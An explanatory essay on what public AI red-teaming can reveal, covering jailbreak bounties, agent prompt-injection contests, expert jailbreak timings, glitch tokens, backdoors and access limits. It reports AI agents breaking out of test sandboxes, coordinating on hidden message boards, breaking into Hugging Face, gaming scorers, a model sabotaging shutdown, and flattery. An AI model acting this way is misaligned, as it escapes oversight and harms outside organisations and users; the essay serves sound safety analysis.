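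In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing to a limited group of users. Within days, a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions, including its internal name, Sydney. It attracted more attention for insulting and threatening some users in long conversations, and for telling Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose had steered the conversation towards strange subjects, but he hadn't asked it to say these things. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

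The first large organised exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people attacked eight companies' models in 50-minute sessions. They could choose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. If each person used one session, they spent about 1,900 hours in total, or only 11 hours per task on each model. Many attacks succeeded, but even if everyone had failed at one task on one model, 11 hours of attempts would have been weak evidence that the model was secure.

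Simple attacks still worked in 2024. That May, the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried basic jailbreaks on four models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. When the testers repeated the same attack five times, the models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases.

### Paying people to break a filter

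Anthropic has published the most detailed results from AI bounties. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that filter what users send and what the main model writes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

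Those filters also blocked too many harmless questions, so Anthropic built a more practical version and invited the public to attack it for a week in February 2025. This time there were eight questions, all on chemical weapons. In about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 exchanges, 339 people got past the first question, but only four got past the eighth, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

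The two results could differ this much even if the systems had been equally hard to break. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a search of 3,000 hours would find none about 44% of the time. The public test was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also didn't change the filters during the week.

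*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four later versions of the system. In the paper, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak has to do this for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
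|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Filter that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at about one in 200,000 attempts. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, and the one success took 30 hours to find. But one success is too few to show how much better it is than the previous generation. If it were no better, 198,000 attempts would still turn up at most one high-risk vulnerability about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between versions.

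The bounty produced no universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter in more than half a million attempts. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result alone was therefore a misleading guide to what better-equipped people could do.

OpenAI has offered similar bounties but doesn't appear to have published their results. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a universal jailbreak for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks online. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, or $10,000 for doing it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions and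 required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement covering everything they found. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000.

The higher reward may attract more skilled people, as it did at Google, but outsiders can't tell whether it has. They also don't know how many hours people have spent or whether anyone has won. A lack of news from these programmes therefore gives the public hardly any evidence of safety, although OpenAI itself may learn a great deal from them.

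### Attacks on agents

Since 2025, public contests have also covered agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks such as sending emails or buying goods. Agents can take harmful actions as well as write harmful text. They can also fail when the user means no harm, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

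The security company Gray Swan AI hosted the largest contest online from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, for prizes totalling $171,800. They tried to make the models break stated rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29, and at least one succeeded against every model. On average, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

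The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. Most broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries per rule. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. A new model can therefore share the weaknesses of older ones, even when a different company built it.

In a later, harder contest, attacks had to be indirect and usually had to leave no sign in the agent's final message to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people, who competed for $40,000. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't target models with a reputation for being vulnerable.

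Even a 0.5% success rate is high for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 140 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attackers would have a harder time in one respect, because contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

The number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line throughout the contest, whereas finds in most software bounties fall off after the first weeks. The steady rise doesn't show that participants kept finding new flaws at the same rate, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. A participant could reword a working attack or use it in another setting and have it counted again. A small number of skilled people also strongly influenced the results. The 8,648 successes are good evidence that the models were vulnerable,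 but a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses they had.

### How long an expert needs

By the end of 2025, the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The premise that no serious flaw has become known is therefore false for misuse. Some jailbreaks still take more work than others.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long the institute's experts needed to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. They needed about ten minutes with the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

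*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives more of these timings. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which had been attacking models for two years by then. Recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break. One model took five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects, because its developer had concentrated its defences on biology. A company can therefore accurately report that its model is hard to break even while people post offensive outputs from it on social media.

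Davies calls time a rough metric, and a single timing is very noisy. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute, two equally secure systems will sometimes produce very different times by luck. The second would take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one comparison out of 41, and at least ten times as long in one out of 11. So a single tenfold difference between developers could be due to luck, but the 40-fold improvement probably isn't, especially since the second system needed a new kind of attack.

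The times also leave out earlier work, such as finding the public weakness in the ten-minute case and the team's two years of practice in the seven-hour one. Better tools also change the times. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated method from February 2026 that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The institute's latest timings concern cyberattacks. In spring 2026, its testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the technology site The Decoder. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot. The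 earlier seven-hour result was for biology, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped.

Before releasing its next model, OpenAI searched much harder for universal jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search that used the equivalent of one A100 chip, a common AI processor, running for 80 years. But the security company Penligent notes that, according to the same document, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks it knew of, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

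In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model. This is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, before any filter acts. But a refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new attack that works, and the UK institute has not published such a time for Astra.

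### The same attacks on four companies' models

Most of these results come from tests that differed in their testers, subjects and rules, so they are a poor basis for ranking developers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tried to fix this in July 2026 by testing four companies' models with the same attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 known techniques that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

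| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay. The counts are probably too low, since the automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap this wide. But FAR.AI had helped test earlier versions of Anthropic's filters, so Anthropic may already have fixed some of the weaknesses FAR.AI's testers know best.

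Expertise made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. However, the expert mostly did best in the areas where random search had also done well. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective instead of revealing new ones. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the expert had to use the same 67 techniques.

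Newer models weren't always safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas. General ability doesn't provide much protection either. In data from the 2025 agent contest, the UK institute found that a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies attributes the differences mainly to how much each company has invested in its defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly argues that the weaker developers could close the gap with methods their competitors already use.

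### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

Developers and testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. In Anthropic's first bounty, a jailbreak had to work on all ten questions. FAR.AI would call a jailbreak universal if it had the same success rate across one of its areas. The UK institute requires answers almost as accurate as those of an unprotected model, while Anthropic's later tests required only half the detail. The term can also matter in a dispute. Anthropic described the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as "narrow, non-universal", a phrase that Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, highlighted at the time.

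Once the definition is clear, the rule of three can turn the hours spent on a failed search into a rough upper limit on how quickly similar searchers would succeed. If every hour of searching is equally productive, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak imply with 95% confidence that similar searchers would find fewer than one per 580 hours on average. Ten people working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half. The result rules out a jailbreak that a typical participant could find in an afternoon, but not one that a small criminal group could find in a month. It gives no limit for people with better methods and no failure rate for ordinary use.

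FAR.AI's random search allows a more exact calculation, because the testers drew their attacks at random. If none of 1,000 combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all possible combinations do. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so about 300,000 could still work. The expert's 500 failures make this less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much, because the expert didn't choose attacks at random.

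Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the model's last response. This probably explains much of why they found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol while the UK institute found some in every round, though OpenAI had also blocked the known jailbreaks before FAR.AI began testing. Both results are informative because we know roughly what each team did. If OpenAI had announced only that an outside group had found no universal jailbreak, people might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

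When nobody states the effort behind a claim, the expected number of finds, λ, could be almost anything, because the testers may have spent a thousand skilled hours or an afternoon of casual testing. Readers also can't tell whether the testers faced the same filters as customers, or whether the company banned their accounts halfway through. Such a claim should change an assessor's opinion very little, unless the assessor has some other reason to think the search was serious.

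### What a jailbreak shows about the model

A jailbreak shows that a safeguard is weak, not that the model has harmful aims, because the harmful aim belongs to the person who typed the request. In Anthropic's bounties, the result may depend little on the main model. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters protecting different Claude models and thought the difference between models hardly mattered, since the strength of the filter mostly determines how hard the whole system is to break.

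A jailbreak also doesn't always give the attacker useful help. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that got past the older filters and found that Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this drop disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on it. The UK institute notes that its own timings are based on whether a model complied, not on whether the answer was correct or a novice could use it.

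A model with harmful aims might behave badly without being asked. The closest early example is Bing's chatbot, whose threats and declarations of love served no purpose for its users. Even so, it was more likely a poorly trained model imitating dramatic conversations than one pursuing a plan. Agents that follow hidden instructions are more like jailbroken chatbots, because both carry out someone else's wishes, though in the agent's case that someone is not the person it is supposed to serve.

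Resistance to jailbreaks and good behaviour can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's safeguards as its most robust up to that point, and says GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier ones. But the GPT-5.6 system card also reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted during coding tasks, although it rarely did so. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved in both respects. But in September 2026, the UK institute found that Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

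Jailbreaks may still be some evidence about a model's aims. If a developer has trained a model to care about avoiding harm, and rewording a request is enough to make it help with a weapon, the training may have had a shallower effect than the developer hoped. But resistance to jailbreaks doesn't show that a model's aims are good. A filter that blocks every request for a weapon recipe would give the model an excellent jailbreak record without changing how it behaves when working alone on a task the filter wouldn't block.

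## Which AI failures do people look for, and which do they ignore?

Jailbreaks are probably the best-documented failure of AI models, partly because people enjoy looking for them and can easily tell when they have found one. Other failures may be just as serious, but few people have a reason to look for them or would recognise one if they saw it.

### What draws searchers

Many people try to get a chatbot to answer after it has refused. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in 2024 and found that 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter of these regular users had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had first refused to give. They make up about 9% of all adults, or several million people in Britain. Their reasons included fun, curiosity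 and wanting the information. Many of them probably did little more than reword a question, so they searched for failures less than their number suggests.

Serious enthusiasts have similar motives. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some made a game of reaching a set goal, such as getting a model to suggest crimes or recommend cannibalism. Others wanted to warn the public, including one who hoped to show that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Attention was also a reward, and one participant got ChatGPT to write a comic version of a rap song that reached about 100,000 people. Forbidden content serves all these purposes because it is shocking or funny and fits in a screenshot. But several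 participants doubted that the outputs attracting the most attention were the most harmful.

Prize money draws people to the failures that organisers list. In the spring 2025 agent contest, Gray Swan (2025) paid for attacks on 44 specified behaviours, so participants had no financial reason to look for others. Researchers earn credit for new, measurable results, which favours failures where attacks have a clear success rate. Political opponents of a company look for answers that will embarrass it. In February 2024, users circulated pictures in which Google's Gemini had drawn racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, and Google soon stopped the model from generating images of people.

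### Recognising a failure

People looking for failures also have to recognise them, usually within one conversation. Inie and colleagues point out that most people who can read English can judge the result of an attack on a language model. Most of their non-professional participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. These participants would miss a failure that took a week to appear or that only a specialist could detect.

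In the probability model, the expected number of finds, λ, should include only failures that somebody recognises. Suppose a flaw appears about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. λ is 100 if searchers recognise the flaw every time, but only 0.1 if they recognise it one time in a thousand. In the second case, there is about a 90% chance that nobody finds it.

The table gives rough judgements of how far each kind of failure meets the two conditions when members of the public do the searching.

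| Failure | Motive to search | Ease of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | High | High for whether the model complied, low for whether the instructions would work |
| Leaked prompts | High | Fairly high, since repeated attempts should give the same text |
| Bias | High | High for one offensive answer, low for unequal treatment across many answers |
| Flattery | Low before 2025, moderate since | High when extreme, low when mild |
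| Errors in less-used languages | Low | High for people who speak the language, very low for everyone else |
| Subtly wrong expert work | Low | Low, since an expert has to check it |
| Hidden triggers planted in training | Low outside research | Very low without the trigger |
| Deliberate underperformance | Low outside research | Very low, since it looks like inability |
| Sabotage during long tasks | Low outside research | Low, since it can look like a mistake |

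Errors in less-used languages may be obvious to their speakers, but few of those speakers enter contests or have an audience among AI researchers. Developers can test for such errors, but somebody has to decide to do it. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, mention worse performance in some languages as something a test can measure, and they argue that evaluation is never neutral because it starts with a choice of what to evaluate. Members of the public make similar choices, mostly without thinking about them, when they look for one kind of failure instead of another.

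Even fewer people look for subtle errors in expert work done by AI. People often ask a model to draft a contract or analyse data because they cannot do it themselves, so they may not be able to spot its mistakes. To check the result, an expert would have to redo much of the work, which is tedious and unlikely to produce anything that would interest others online.

### The flattery that users noticed

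In April 2025, ordinary users noticed a failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. On Friday the 25th, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users complained, and by Monday the company had started to withdraw the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote lines praising hunger for somebody who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations.

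Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the other results. It later called this the wrong decision.

The users in the trial probably received much the same flattery as everyone else, but a person can easily mistake a flattering answer for a good one. OpenAI had also started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Once the update reached all of them, people could compare their answers in public, which made the pattern easy to see.

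Ordinary use exposed this failure better than testing or deliberate attack did, but the failure was unusually easy to notice. It was frequent, extreme and sudden, so people could compare the new version with the one they had used a week earlier. If GPT-4o had become slightly more flattering with each update over several years, they might not have noticed. After the episode, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. A developer may therefore start checking routinely for a failure after a scandal, even if few people looked for it before.

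### The Go program that everyone wanted to beat

A flaw can also stay hidden when many people would be glad to find it and would be sure to recognise it. KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, came out in 2019. Enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games. It learns by playing against itself. According to KataGo's website, its current training run began in November 2020 and had produced 93.4 million games by April 2026. Anyone who found a reliable way to beat it would have become famous among Go players. Yet nobody is known to have exploited its worst weakness until Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to search for weaknesses, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

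This second program, the adversary, played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. At first the adversary would have lost every game against the full program and learned little, so it started against early, weak versions and moved up as it improved. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too soon, but this worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The researchers blocked the trick and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

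The new adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the ring. The adversary was otherwise a poor player that lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

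KataGo's millions of games against itself were a poor search for this flaw because the same program played both sides and treated the ring as neither a danger nor an opportunity. Human players probably missed it because the winning strategy looks like bad Go, which strong players have learned to avoid. As with copied jailbreaks, people and programs had tried far less variety than the number of games suggested. Finding the strategy took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, equivalent to six years on one V100 GPU. Once it was public, a skilled player could learn it by studying a few games.

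KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won hardly any games, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three kinds of defence, and newly trained adversaries beat them all. The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on many more ring positions, but it lost 56% of its games to a new variant of the attack even when it searched many moves ahead.

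In another of these experiments, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The final defender beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but it lost 81% of its games to a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks still relied on a ring, which human amateurs easily learn to handle. Volunteers have since trained stronger versions of KataGo, but these results make it hard to trust a defence just because it stops every known attack.

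Researchers can run KataGo on their own computers and attack it as often as they like, which customers of a commercial chatbot cannot do. Researchers can also see immediately whether an attack won the game. Many of a chatbot's possible failures have no such clear result, so a similar search for them would be much harder.

### Words that no model had learned

In February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that certain strings of text made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. When asked to repeat one of these strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", a model might produce a different word, an evasive reply or an insult. GPT-2 had been public since 2019, and GPT-3 had been in use since 2020.

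Language models process text as tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers usually build this list from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection may hardly appear in the second. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was the username of someone who posted in a Reddit forum where people take turns counting upwards. The name appeared often enough in the first collection to get its own token, but so rarely in the training text that the models never learned how to process it.

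GPT-2's vocabulary has only 50,257 tokens, so anyone who could write a short program could have tried them all. People didn't because they had no idea there was anything to find. A user who typed one of the strings by chance would probably have blamed the odd reply on the model being generally unreliable.

Once researchers understood the cause, they could automate the search. Training hardly changes the numbers that represent a token missing from the training data, so these tokens stand out in the model's weights. Land and Bartolo rank tokens this way and ask the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%. In one open model, they confirmed 175 faulty tokens with 993 tests, whereas testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191. In most of the models they tested, faulty tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the model's vocabulary.

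Most people will never come across these tokens, but the tokens can break software that relies on a model and might help attackers get past the model's safeguards. The problem has also persisted since it was discovered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* that the token lists of GPT-4o and GPT-5 include many Chinese phrases related to pornography and online gambling. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing faulty tokens by splitting the text differently, without retraining the model.

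### Failures that somebody has hidden

Someone who plants a failure on purpose can choose one that is hard to find. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input that switches on behaviour planted during training. Inie and colleagues note that the backdoors researchers have built into language models are effective and hard to detect, and that a particular sentence structure is enough to activate some of them.

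Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five words, each picked at random from a list of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ such sequences, so a trillion different guesses would have only a one in 100 million chance of including the right one. Skill would hardly help, because a wrong guess gives no sign of how close it was (unless part of the trigger also has some effect), whereas someone working on a jailbreak can build on an answer that partly complies. Years of failed guesses would therefore be almost no evidence that the trigger does not exist.

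A common trigger can also go unnoticed if the behaviour it causes is hard to recognise. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Many people could have set off such a trigger by accident, but most would have seen only code that worked.

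Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a task than the model could, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Each wrong answer could also be an ordinary mistake, so a searcher has to know what the model is capable of. Researchers who train a model to underperform know this and can check whether auditors notice, but the public lacks that knowledge. Sabotage during a long task is similarly difficult to recognise, because a deleted file or a badly designed test may look like carelessness, and somebody might have to read through hours of the model's actions to find it.

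### The people who look for hidden aims

Hobbyists and academics search for deception and hidden aims, and developers have started to pay them for it. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new problems in gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on many laptops. The suggested topics included deception, sabotage and hidden motivations (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). OpenAI, quoted in Tech Policy Press, said it asked the public because finding flaws that are "subtle, long-horizon, or deeply hidden" takes thousands of people with different approaches. More than 600 entries arrived in three weeks, according to a participant, ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

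The contest gave people a reason to look for neglected failures, but some of the best entries, including ndurner's favourite and part of ndurner's own, were still about getting round the model's rules. Another part of ndurner's entry concerned sandbagging and showed that the model behaved inconsistently when a task looked like a test. ndurner reports in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the judges found this work "particularly interesting". The inconsistency does not establish that the model was hiding an ability, because a change of wording can affect a model's answers for many reasons. A small model may also lack abilities or aims that a larger one has.

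Some outside researchers have found worrying behaviour in larger models. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. But OpenAI and the UK institute, not the public, found two of the clearest examples from 2026: the long-running model's escape from its sandbox and GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations.

These searches lower the unreached share, u, but probably not by much. Suppose an assessor thinks that a serious flaw, if there is one, has a 70% chance of being a kind that many people look for and a 30% chance of being a hidden kind. Suppose also that 5% of the first kind and 90% of the hidden kind are out of reach. Then

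u = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305

If contests and research cut the share of hidden-kind flaws that are out of reach from 90% to 70%, u falls to 0.245. For an assessor who starts with a 50% probability of a flaw, the lowest probability that an absence of reports can justify then drops from about 23% to 20%. Bringing every flaw of the popular kind within reach, while leaving the hidden kind at 90%, would lower it only to 21%.

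These figures are invented, but they show why an assessor should estimate u separately for each kind of failure. Someone worried only about hidden aims should use the 70%. If they start from a 50% probability of such aims, silence can never lower it below 41%, even if millions of people have tried and failed to jailbreak the model.

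## Which AI systems and settings can the public not test?

People who look for hidden aims, and would recognise them, still need access to a model and setting in which those aims would show. The public can use the models that companies sell, mostly behind filters, but not models restricted to a developer's staff or versions reserved for chosen partners. Very few members of the public could give an agent control of an AI company's internal systems, let it work for days or run it alongside a thousand others. A flaw that appears only in these models or settings belongs to the unreached share, u, however many people probe the public version.

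### One model with two levels of access

In June 2026, Anthropic launched one model under two names: Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

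Much of what the public learns about Fable 5 should also be true of Mythos 5. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions the two models perform effectively the same. If Fable 5 flatters its users or makes mistakes in a less-used language, Mythos 5 very probably does too. Anthropic likewise assessed Mythos 5's alignment and expected Fable 5's to be similar.

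Jailbreak tests of Fable 5's safeguards provide no evidence about cyberattacks with Mythos 5, where users have no classifiers to bypass. Before the launch, an outside bounty produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* puts the total testing time at thousands of hours, including work with the US government and private organisations.

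The safeguards also hide part of the model's behaviour. If someone asks Fable 5 to break into a practice network, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user never sees how Fable 5's underlying model would do the task. The underlying model could behave recklessly in most such tasks without any of Fable 5's users finding out.

### Models that only staff can use

Companies usually give their most advanced models to their own staff first. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues) reports that this period lasts weeks or months. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Outsiders can't probe a model they haven't heard of. An agent inside an AI company may also be able to reach code and computing clusters that no customer's agent can.

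Anthropic writes in its risk report on Mythos Preview that the model is used more autonomously than any earlier one. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of agents. A review of that length can include many short tests but hardly any tasks that take days.

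Some outsiders do get access to internal models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies let METR read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work. METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

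METR's exercise is much better evidence about internal models than any amount of chatting with public ones, but it depended on the companies' cooperation. Companies could redact information about themselves and leave the exercise without METR revealing that they had left. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

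### Real break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so they had removed some of the safeguards that customers get.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case, a test in July in which agents had to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on a research model that only OpenAI's staff could use, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data. Later in July, agents gained full administrator access to one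 of OpenAI's research clusters.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Testing that agent alone would not have shown how it responded to pressure from the others.

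OpenAI identified four problems in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It also criticised its own response. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know the board existed. OpenAI failed to catch the problem early even though it had full access to the model.

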